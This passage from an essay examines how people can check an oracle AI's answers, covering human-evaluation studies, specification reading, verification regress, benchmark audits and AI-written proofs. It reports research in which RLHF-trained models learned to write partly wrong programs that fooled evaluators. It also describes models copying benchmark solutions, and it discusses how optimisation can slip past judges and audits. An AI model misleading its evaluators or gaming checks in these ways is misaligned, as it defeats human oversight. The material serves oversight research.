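The user could also read the full list. At one effect a minute, this would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and a drug company would gladly spend that time. So the preview problem is manageable when the list is short enough to read and each entry is easy to understand. It is much worse for a plan that would change an economy, where the unwelcome result may come from thousands of effects that each look harmless.

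Instead of relying on the summary, the user could ask directly about the eyes, which would work if the oracle knew the answer and gave it honestly. But the user would have to think to ask about the eyes, and if they had thought of them earlier, they could have included retinal damage in S.

### What happened when people judged model answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used models with about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and compared people's judgements of answers the models gave before and after RLHF.

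In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write tests and run it. Correct judgements earned them more money. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. They took the right answers from untimed readers in the reading task and from about 34 tests per program in the programming task.

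They trained the reading model with two reward functions. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
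| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guesses.

The programming task resembles an oracle user's situation. During training, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, so S was those two tests and I was a program that worked on every input. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because students in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, with an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The trained model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators devised. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Nobody had rewarded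 the model for deception. The evaluators' checks failed because they resembled the tests that the search had already satisfied.

The time limits probably account for some of the damage. An average person needs about fifteen minutes to read a passage of that length, and the evaluators had three. A company about to manufacture a drug would take longer. But each evaluator was given a specific question with a right answer, while a user looking for a mismatch has to notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

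Help from another AI is an obvious remedy. Leike reports that a model's critiques helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they did unaided, in a task that wasn't hard for them. He suspects that they may not have been very careful. An increase of that size can also leave many flaws unfound, since someone who found four flaws in ten unaided would find only six with the critiques.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging questions with access to answers from an AI that was usually but not always right. One approach required them to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is far from simple. Part of the difficulty is that if the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 95 per cent of the time but will catch none of its mistakes.

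*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports another experiment, in which paid participants rated the factual accuracy of sentences written by an AI. Some also saw an AI assistant's fact-check of each sentence, with a warning that it might mislead them, so the researchers could compare ratings made with and without the assistant. This kind of help is worth having only if the person and the assistant together do better than the assistant alone, because otherwise the person adds nothing to the check.

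Peer review of research papers is closer to an adequacy check, because a reviewer may object to anything, including the choice of question. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial with a submission to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from the same AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from five points to one.

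The paper raises the possibility that such critiques anchor people, so that they stay too close to the first opinion they see. If the reviewer who gave a 3 had noticed a serious fault that the AI missed, four people relying on the AI's critique might all have missed it too. In the other half of the trial, an AI read the original reviewers' critiques and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. It inferred a 6 from the critique by the reviewer who had given a 3, so either the critique left out some of that reviewer's judgement or the AI failed to pick it up. The trial used a single paper and four people in each group, which is too little data to show how common either effect is.

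### What a clean audit allows

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong proposes exhaustively checking a random sample of answers. This avoids the time pressure in these experiments, because people can spend months on each sampled answer when they don't have to check the rest.

If all 1,000 answers in the sample are good, the earlier calculation puts the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. For a clean sample of n answers, the largest failure rate p that remains plausible at the same 95 per cent confidence is:

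p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A good shortcut is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If one answer in the thousand is bad, the limit rises to about 0.47 per cent.

A limit of 0.3 per cent allows about 3,000 bad answers in a million. Someone who acts on 100 answers at that rate has a 26 per cent chance of using at least one bad one. Lowering the limit to 300 in a million takes 10,000 clean checks. If a million answers contain one bad one, users have to check 950,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. An audit can therefore justify trusting an oracle with work where a few failures are tolerable, but not where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

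The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every bad answer in the sample. If they recognise only a fraction d of them, a clean audit limits p × d, so the limit on p rises to 0.3 per cent divided by d. The evaluators in the reading task accepted 65.1 per cent of wrong answers after the task-specific training, so their d was 0.349. Auditors who did no better could rule out only failure rates above about 0.86 per cent, or 8,600 in a million. If nobody recognises a certain kind of fault, d is zero for that fault and a clean audit sets no limit on how often it occurs.

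Armstrong hopes that the risk of getting caught will also encourage the oracle to behave better. The risk might discourage lies, but it gives an oracle that has honestly searched for the cheapest compound satisfying S no reason to search differently.

The audit also covers only questions that people could have answered themselves. Harder questions may have a higher rate of mismatches even if the oracle is honest, because they need a stronger search, which in the earlier example was more likely to return a harmful compound.

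Even for questions whose answers people can check, the auditors have to decide how much checking is enough to approve an answer. If they follow patients for only six months, they will approve compounds that damage the retina after three years.

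## Checking by reading the specification

A user who can't judge the solution could read the specification S instead. For the blood-pressure drug, S is twenty-one short conditions, while a full account of what the compound does in the body could run to thousands of pages. The user also has to read S only once, because it applies to every solution the oracle might propose.

To judge whether S is adequate, the reader has to understand each condition and then consider everything the conditions jointly permit, including solutions nobody has thought of. Researchers have tested people on both, using small specifications for things like robots and panels of lights.

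### Would every permitted plan win?

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. Two of its operators, G ("at every moment") and F ("at some moment"), each take a time interval. If p is a patient's blood pressure and time is measured in weeks, G[4,12](p < 140) requires the pressure to stay below 140 from week 4 to week 12. F[4,12](p < 140) requires only that it be below 140 at least once in that period, so a drug that worked for a single afternoon would pass.

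Engineers use formulas like these to constrain robots, and often claim that people can check a robot's rules by reading them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence for such claims in 25 papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022. Three of the papers cited relevant social science, and none had tested its claim on anyone other than its authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify and verify systems. Participants saw a map for a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned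 more for each correct answer.

In this game, I is the set of winning plans. A specification is valid if at least one plan meets it and every plan that meets it wins (S ⊆ I). Unlike the buyer of a new drug, participants knew exactly what I was, but they were right only 45 per cent of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

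Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan shows that S and I overlap, but it doesn't show that S lies inside I. Siu and colleagues point to signs of the same tendency in earlier studies of two other formal languages.

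The specifications appeared in three formats: formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols were not the only source of difficulty.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better. They were also very confident, about equally so in their wrong answers and their right ones. The finding is tentative because there were only 13 such people, but it suggests that a user would learn little by asking expert readers whether they are sure.

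The study closest to a replication came from the same laboratory a year later. In this second paper, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people better at the task. This time 55 participants each judged ten specifications, answering only "valid" or "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw routes to support their answers. They had to draw three routes that met the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that met it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software also rejected any route that broke the specification.

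Average accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The two groups that drew routes spent 36 and 40 minutes on the task, about twice the control group's 20. Their accuracy was 66 and 67 per cent, which didn't differ significantly from the control group's 62.

The routes people drew help explain why the extra work achieved so little. In the group that didn't get the software's corrections, 34 per cent of the routes broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. So some people probably made the correct rejection because they had drawn losing routes that the specification ruled out.

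The tendency to approve invalid specifications did not reappear in this experiment, so the evidence for it is mixed. Familiarity with formal methods did not predict accuracy, although only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

Suppose a reader is right 65 per cent of the time about both valid and invalid specifications, and one specification in ten is invalid. Out of 1,000 specifications, the reader approves 585 valid ones and 35 invalid ones. Only 5.6 per cent of the approved specifications are invalid, down from 10 per cent before the review. But the reader also rejects 315 valid specifications to catch 65 invalid ones, so a user who sends every rejected specification back for revision will mostly be revising valid ones.

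One participant in the second experiment found a better way to read the specification: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. This participant was looking for a member of S outside I rather than for reassurance. Hurley and colleagues propose testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are used to finding gaps in rules, would do better than experts in formal methods.

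Experienced engineers with weeks to work and a stake in the result would presumably do better than volunteers in a single sitting. Siu and colleagues cite older research on Z, another specification language, which found that years of experience best predicted accurate reading. But even the longest specification in these experiments had only 97 symbols, and the participants had a complete statement of what winning meant, so none of them had to notice that a requirement was missing from their own idea of success.

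### Misreading a single formula

Readers have to understand a specification's individual formulas before they can think about what it permits. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread linear temporal logic, a related notation that describes a sequence of states instead of continuous time. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the notation at a research talk, and the audience, which knew some of the logic, did not correct it.

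The researchers asked students on an applied logic course, and other researchers who had used the notation before, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In this logic, a formula without a time operator applies only to the first state. Suppose a trial's rules should stop treatment the day after a patient's vision blurs. The formula "blurred implies next(stopped)" requires this only if the vision blurs on day one, so treatment can continue if it first blurs on day two. The correct formula is "always(blurred implies next(stopped))". The two are easy to confuse because English readers assume the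 "always" without thinking.

People reading formulas often had trouble with "until". In this logic, "x until y" guarantees that y will happen, but half of the 2021 students showed signs of thinking that x could go on forever. A reader who makes this mistake would think that "treatment continues until a doctor reviews the case" allows the trial to go without any review.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary formulas. Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that had produced the most revealing mistakes in an earlier class of 90 students. Some of the writing errors were also reasonable interpretations of ambiguous English. When told that a blue light "will turn on", some students wrote a formula that required the light to be off first, but the researchers had meant only that it would be on now or later.

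But a specification has many lines, and misreading even one can hide a mismatch. If a reader misunderstands one line in fifty, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of understanding all twenty-one conditions for the drug is 0.98²¹, or about 65 per cent.

More encouragingly, people in all three groups made far fewer mistakes when reading formulas than when writing them. This suggests that a second person who reads S and explains it back in plain English could catch some of the author's slips, such as a missing "always".

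### Specifications that experts had already approved

Reviewers can also do better by working in teams and taking their time. OpenAI arranged a review of this kind for SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that measures how well AI models repair real software. Each task comes from a bug report in a public project, and a model's repair succeeds if it passes hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, some tests check that the repair resolves the reported issue, and others check that it hasn't broken unrelated code. Here the tests are S, and I is a proper repair of the reported bug.

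OpenAI knew that some of the original tests rejected good repairs and that some bug reports were too vague, so software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three of them examining each task independently. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. AI companies were soon reporting their scores on it whenever they released a major model.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review. The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 16 per cent of the vetted set was faulty.

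In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a good repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so repairs that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't part of the task. For example, one original repair had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three even though the task description included only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

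Narrow and wide tests both reject correct work, which is less dangerous than accepting wrong work. The audit could hardly have found many tests that accept wrong work, because it sampled tasks that o3 often failed. If a task's tests accepted almost any repair, o3 would have passed every time, and the task would never have reached the auditors. Measuring how often the tests accept wrong work would require sampling repairs that passed and judging them against the original bug reports.

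The audit did find a different reason to distrust a pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called edit_only, which the task didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered this parameter from the software's release notes. The repair may have been good, but it isn't evidence that the model can repair software it has never seen, which is what people wanted the score to measure.

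OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI had released this harder set, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement and that the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks.

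An oracle's user would most like to know how often the tests accept bad repairs, and the 30 per cent figure doesn't estimate that. A user who saw only that figure might conclude that S needed loosening, even though some of its tests might already be too lax.

### Scoring a specification against examples

Three reviewers had checked each task and missed faults that became much easier to find once strong models had tried the tasks. A user can test the specification S in a similar way before asking an oracle for anything. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, describes a method that uses examples of right and wrong answers. Lahiri starts from the premise that only the user can settle whether a specification is right, so software can only gather evidence about it.

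Let T be a list of pairs (i, o), where i is an input and o is an output that the user accepts as correct. S is sound on T if it accepts every o in the list. To measure completeness, the user or a program alters the correct outputs to make wrong ones and counts how many S rejects:

completeness = altered outputs that S rejects ÷ all altered outputs.

Soundness tests whether I ⊆ S and completeness tests whether S ⊆ I, but only on these examples. A low completeness score is therefore the warning sign for the more dangerous mismatch, in which S contains something outside I.

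In the sorting example, the user's specification S requires only that the output be in ascending order. For the input (3, 1, 2), S accepts the correct output, (1, 2, 3), so it is sound on this example. The following results are from checking four altered outputs against S and against a second specification, which also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

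| Altered output | Ascending order | Ascending order and same elements |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | rejects | rejects |
| (1, 3, 2) | rejects | rejects |
| (1, 2, 2) | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |
| Completeness | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The score exposes the missing requirement even if nobody noticed it when reading S. It also shows the user two wrong outputs that S accepts, which is more helpful than a reviewer's feeling that something is wrong.

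Lahiri gives a similar case from published research. A language model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and prohibited repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated testing showed that the empty list always satisfies it. It should also have required every element in both lists to appear in the result. Across the collection of specifications, the testing found three that the reviewers had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

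The score depends heavily on which examples people choose. "Ascending order" scores 100 per cent if all the altered outputs swap two neighbouring numbers, as (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) do, but zero if they all delete a number, giving (2, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 2). Soundness has the same weakness. The input (3, 1, 2) has no repeated numbers, so it can't reveal that a user typed < instead of ≤.

For something as simple as sorting, a computer can avoid this problem by trying every candidate answer. There are 40 lists of at most three numbers that use only 1, 2 and 3, including the empty list. One is the right answer for (3, 1, 2). Of the other 39, "ascending order" accepts 19 and rejects 20, so its completeness is about 51 per cent. Adding "same elements" rules out the remaining 19.

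Even then, the user has tested only one input. Suppose S requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain every number in the input and no others, but doesn't specify how many times each must appear. This version also rejects all 39 wrong lists for (3, 1, 2), but for the input (5, 2, 2) it accepts (2, 5), which is missing a 2.

### Alterations nobody thinks of

For larger problems, nobody can try every wrong answer, so the choice of alterations matters. Lahiri argues that they should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. Real bugs are a harder test than random changes. Lahiri reports that researchers tried specifications written by language models on hundreds of known bugs in large Java projects. The specifications caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.

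Another way to find useful examples is to look for ambiguities in the request. Lahiri helped develop TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a user's request and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. If a user asks for the shared elements of two lists, some programs will return (2, 2) for the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3), and others will return (2). TiCoder asks the user whether (2, 2) is correct. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep repeats.

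In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement is plausible because the developers judged one concrete example at a time, which is much easier than reasoning about everything a specification allows. However, TiCoder can't generate a question about a point on which all its candidate programs agree.

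The blood-pressure drug's specification, S, would get a perfect completeness score. Suppose the user takes the trial results of a compound that doctors already trust and makes twenty-one altered versions, each with one figure changed. The first version reduces the fall in pressure to 6 points, and each of the other twenty raises one listed side effect above its limit. S rejects all twenty-one.

A program could make those changes without help because all the figures are in the results, but it couldn't add damage to the retina because the trial doesn't measure it. In the sorting example, the output is the whole answer, so every fault is there for a program to find, whereas the trial results include only the measurements somebody thought to take. If an eye specialist added retinal damage as a 22nd alteration, S would accept it, the score would fall to 21 out of 22, and the user would know which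 condition to add.

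## Why a verification tool brings the problem back

The user might hope that a more powerful tool would find the missing condition without an eye specialist's help. Software can compare long designs with long lists of requirements, and it doesn't get tired or skip a page.

A verifier V is sound if it accepts a solution x only when x satisfies S:

V accepts (x, S) → S(x).

The user wants I(x), and to get there from S(x) they need a second premise:

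for every solution y, S(y) → I(y).

This is the adequacy claim, S ⊆ I, and a sound verifier provides no evidence for it. In the blood-pressure drug example, a perfect verifier would confirm that the compound meets all twenty-one conditions and accept it, even though it damages the retina. The user could rely on a weaker premise that covers only x, S(x) → I(x). But once S(x) is known, proving this premise is equivalent to proving I(x), so the user would have to judge the compound directly, which is the work they wanted the tool to do.

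A second tool could test the premise, but it would need something to compare S with. Since I has no written form, the user has to write a formal stand-in, I₁. Suppose I₁ requires that the drug reduce the function of the heart, liver, kidneys and lungs by no more than 5 per cent within two years. The tool looks for an imaginary drug that meets all twenty-one conditions but violates I₁, and finds one that slowly damages the kidneys. The user adds a condition about kidneys to S, which improves it, but neither S nor I₁ covers the eyes.

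To test I₁, the user writes a broader stand-in, I₂, which applies the same limit to every organ in an anatomy textbook. A third tool compares the two and reports that I₁ leaves out the eyes, among other organs. The user adds them all. A compound that damages the retina after three years still passes, because both stand-ins stop at two years. The argument for the compound is now:

V accepts (x, S) → S(x) → I₁(x) → I₂(x) → I(x).

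The tools have checked every step except the last, and that step has the same form as the premise the user started with. The user might as well discard S and I₁ and test compounds against I₂ directly. Each level has given the user a better specification, which may be well worth the trouble, but the user still has to judge whether that specification is good enough.

### Who checks the checker?

People worried about regresses like this long before anyone proposed using oracles. Some have asked whether the checking program is reliable, and others have asked whether it checks for the right thing.

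On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station's radar had picked up the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) concludes that a proof that the system was correct probably wouldn't have prevented the false alarm, because the designers' model of the world left out the moon's effect on the radar. They would have based both the program and its specification on that model, and the proof would only have shown that the program matched the specification.

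Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Logicians had a precise mathematical theory of how a description relates to a model, but he knew of no theory of how the model relates to the world. Simulations don't show how the model relates to the world, because they run inside the model too.

One of Smith's examples is a factoring program with the same flaw as the request that accepted 1 × 8,051. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer changes the specification to exclude 1, the next program may return −1 and −14. Smith also imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, and so might a machine that fires projectiles when somebody opens the door. But a good refrigerator would break the contract as soon as its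 owner unplugged it.

Smith still thought such proofs were useful, since trying to construct one often reveals mistakes. But the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a magazine column that egdaylight quotes on a blog about the history of computing.

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which have physical effects when they run on a machine. He concluded that verification could never completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He also asked how anyone would verify the verifying programs.

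The article caused an uproar. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) recalls it as a claim that program verification is impossible, and offers a refutation a few lines long. Verifying a program means comparing it with some specification S. If S is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but every program satisfies that S, so a user learns nothing from the proof about what the program does.

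Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that if one agent checks a proof, another has to check that agent, and so on until no agents are left. The last agent is typically a single human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. He concludes that more checking can give people as much assurance as they are willing to pay for, but never certainty.

Combining verifiers makes the check against specification S more reliable. If three verifiers with unrelated faults each wrongly accept one in every hundred compounds that fail S, all three will wrongly accept only one in a million. But all three will correctly accept the compound that damages the retina, because it satisfies S.

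A more recent paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), argues that the regress is one obstacle that recurs at every level. It relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given property, apart from trivial properties that all programs have or none do. The paper extends this to whether an AI that modifies itself will keep a property such as safety. A second AI that supervises the first faces the same obstacle, so any finite chain of supervisors ends with one that is uncertified.

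Rice's theorem matters less to an oracle's user than to someone supervising an autonomous machine. It rules out a procedure that works for every program, but many individual programs can still be proved correct, and the user can reject any answer that comes without a proof. The user also faces the earlier difficulty of stating the desired property formally, which the theorem assumes somebody has already done.

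### Where checked systems went wrong

If proofs only establish agreement with S, the faults in verified systems should mostly lie outside the part that the proof covers. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate work across several computers and whose creators had proved their central parts correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

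Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. None were found in the protocols that the proofs covered, so the proofs had worked as intended. Most of the failures came from false assumptions about the surrounding code, much as the Thule station failed because of a false assumption about radar echoes.

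Only three of the 16 bugs were specification errors, but that doesn't show that such errors are rare, because they are harder to notice than a server crash. Testers can recognise an error in S only if they know what S should have required.

In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever decides whether a program passed a test, not an AI that answers questions. The test-oracle problem is that checking a complicated calculation requires the right answer, and the software that computes that answer may be just as complicated and need testing itself. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, points out that every test run uses the test oracle without testing it.

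Chen audited the scoring program of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers by changing a company's database. In the retail tasks, the program compares the database at the end of a session with the one a reference solution would have produced. To get the reference version, it resets the database and runs the reference solution on it, but it never restores the agent's version.

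Chen's software scored each session separately after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution. The scoring program was therefore comparing the reference solution with itself, so an agent that said goodbye without changing anything would pass the database check. The benchmark's own software isn't affected, because it uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again.

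Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 sessions on clean copies of the database, and the number that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. For a session to count as a success, the agent's replies also had to include certain information. The overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent, so about 31 per cent of the recorded successes were false. The correction lowered the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 points, and the agent with the highest recorded score dropped to third, although its original lead had been too small to mean much.

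Chen's audit consists of eight checks, several of which use cases with a known verdict. For example, the reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail. To test these checks, Chen put faults into the scoring program, and the checks caught 54 of 57. The three misses were the same fault in three different settings. So Chen had to check the checks too, but didn't need another layer of checking after that, because the test cases had answers that were already known.

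However, the known answers came from the benchmark. If a reference solution refunded the wrong item, it would still pass, and none of the eight checks would detect the error. Chen's audit shows whether the scoring program applies the benchmark's standard. Someone would have to read the customer's request to decide whether that standard is right.

### A short statement and a long proof

The regress would be less worrying if each level were much smaller than the one before, since people could eventually reach one small enough to check by hand. Mathematics comes closest to this. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof is so long that few people can check it, but its statement is very short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If somebody writes the proof in Lean, the software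 can check it, and a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem.

Suppose a careful reader misses something important on one page in a hundred. That reader has a 0.7 per cent chance of reading a 500-page proof without missing anything important, but a 98 per cent chance with a two-page statement. Miranda concludes that checking a translation takes far less effort than checking a proof, though he warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement "is worse than no proof at all".

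Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These systems have known design flaws, so Sarma and Hay suggest connecting them to theorem provers to make their answers more trustworthy. They limit the proposal to mathematical computation and don't claim it would work for oracles in general.

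OpenAI used this approach on a large scale when it released mathematical results on 6 October 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it.

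A proof checker would find a sign error that breaks a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the majority that have no Lean proof, and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the changes dealt with problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The list doesn't show how many changes corrected a statement that misrepresented the original problem, an error that a proof checker would miss. To measure how well people check formal statements, experts would have to compare the Lean versions with the original problems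 and count how many match.

People can easily misunderstand what a machine has verified, as an independent check of an OpenAI result shows. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

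If Hansen is right, the theorem is safe, because the truth of the result depends only on the Lean proof and its statement. But no machine has checked the paper's argument, and mathematicians who study it to learn the method might assume that the Lean proof verifies it because the two were published together.

It also matters who writes the formal statement. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of ten earlier results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, so a reader has to check a formal statement that may have come from the same system as the proof. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture avoided this problem because its formal statement came first.

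Some mathematicians suspect that the model itself chose some of the October problems, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. If they are right, no person had a question in mind to compare those statements with, and readers can only judge whether the results are worth having.

On 26 October, OpenAI also said that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to coordinate the checking, and that OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version at their request. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they should be able to tell if the Lean statement differs from what they meant.

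A drug company has no equivalent of those two readers. A theorem's statement can be short because mathematicians have already agreed on definitions of words such as "prime" and "polynomial", which thousands of people have used and corrected. Nobody has a definition of "harmless to patients" that is both short and exact. Miranda is optimistic that mathematics can express most of what people care about, including love. Even if he is right, somebody would have to write those definitions correctly, and people have done poorly at judging much simpler specifications for robots in a game.

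Shortening a specification also protects only against misreading. If the user deletes one of the twenty-one conditions for the drug, S becomes easier to read but permits more harm. A reader who understands every word can still fail to notice that S doesn't mention the eyes.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

Another way to escape the regress is to stop writing formal stand-ins. A developer could instead train a model, J, on many solutions and people's opinions of them, so that it predicts what people would think of new ones. The user would then ask the oracle for a compound that satisfies S and that J predicts people would approve of.

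J could use information that the user left out of S. For example, hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and some autoimmune diseases, can damage the retina after years of use. A model trained on text about the drug might detect that the proposed compound is chemically similar to it and flag possible eye damage without being prompted. A verifier that tests only the twenty-one conditions could not do this.

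But the user must now assume that any solution that satisfies S and passes J's check also satisfies I. J learned from people's verdicts, so it may repeat their mistakes, such as approving a drug after only six months of results.

The oracle's search makes J's mistakes more important than its average accuracy suggests. Take the thousand compounds that satisfy S, of which ten damage the retina and are also the cheapest. Suppose J approves all the good compounds and correctly rejects each harmful one with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. If the user picks at random from the compounds that J approves, the chance of getting a harmful one is about 0.05 per cent. If the oracle reports the cheapest, it needs only one of the ten to get past J, and the chance of that is

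1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

J has still helped, because without it the cheapest compound would always have been harmful. But with a hundred cheap, harmful compounds instead of ten, the chance rises to 99.4 per cent. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because if J has never encountered this kind of damage, it may approve all ten.

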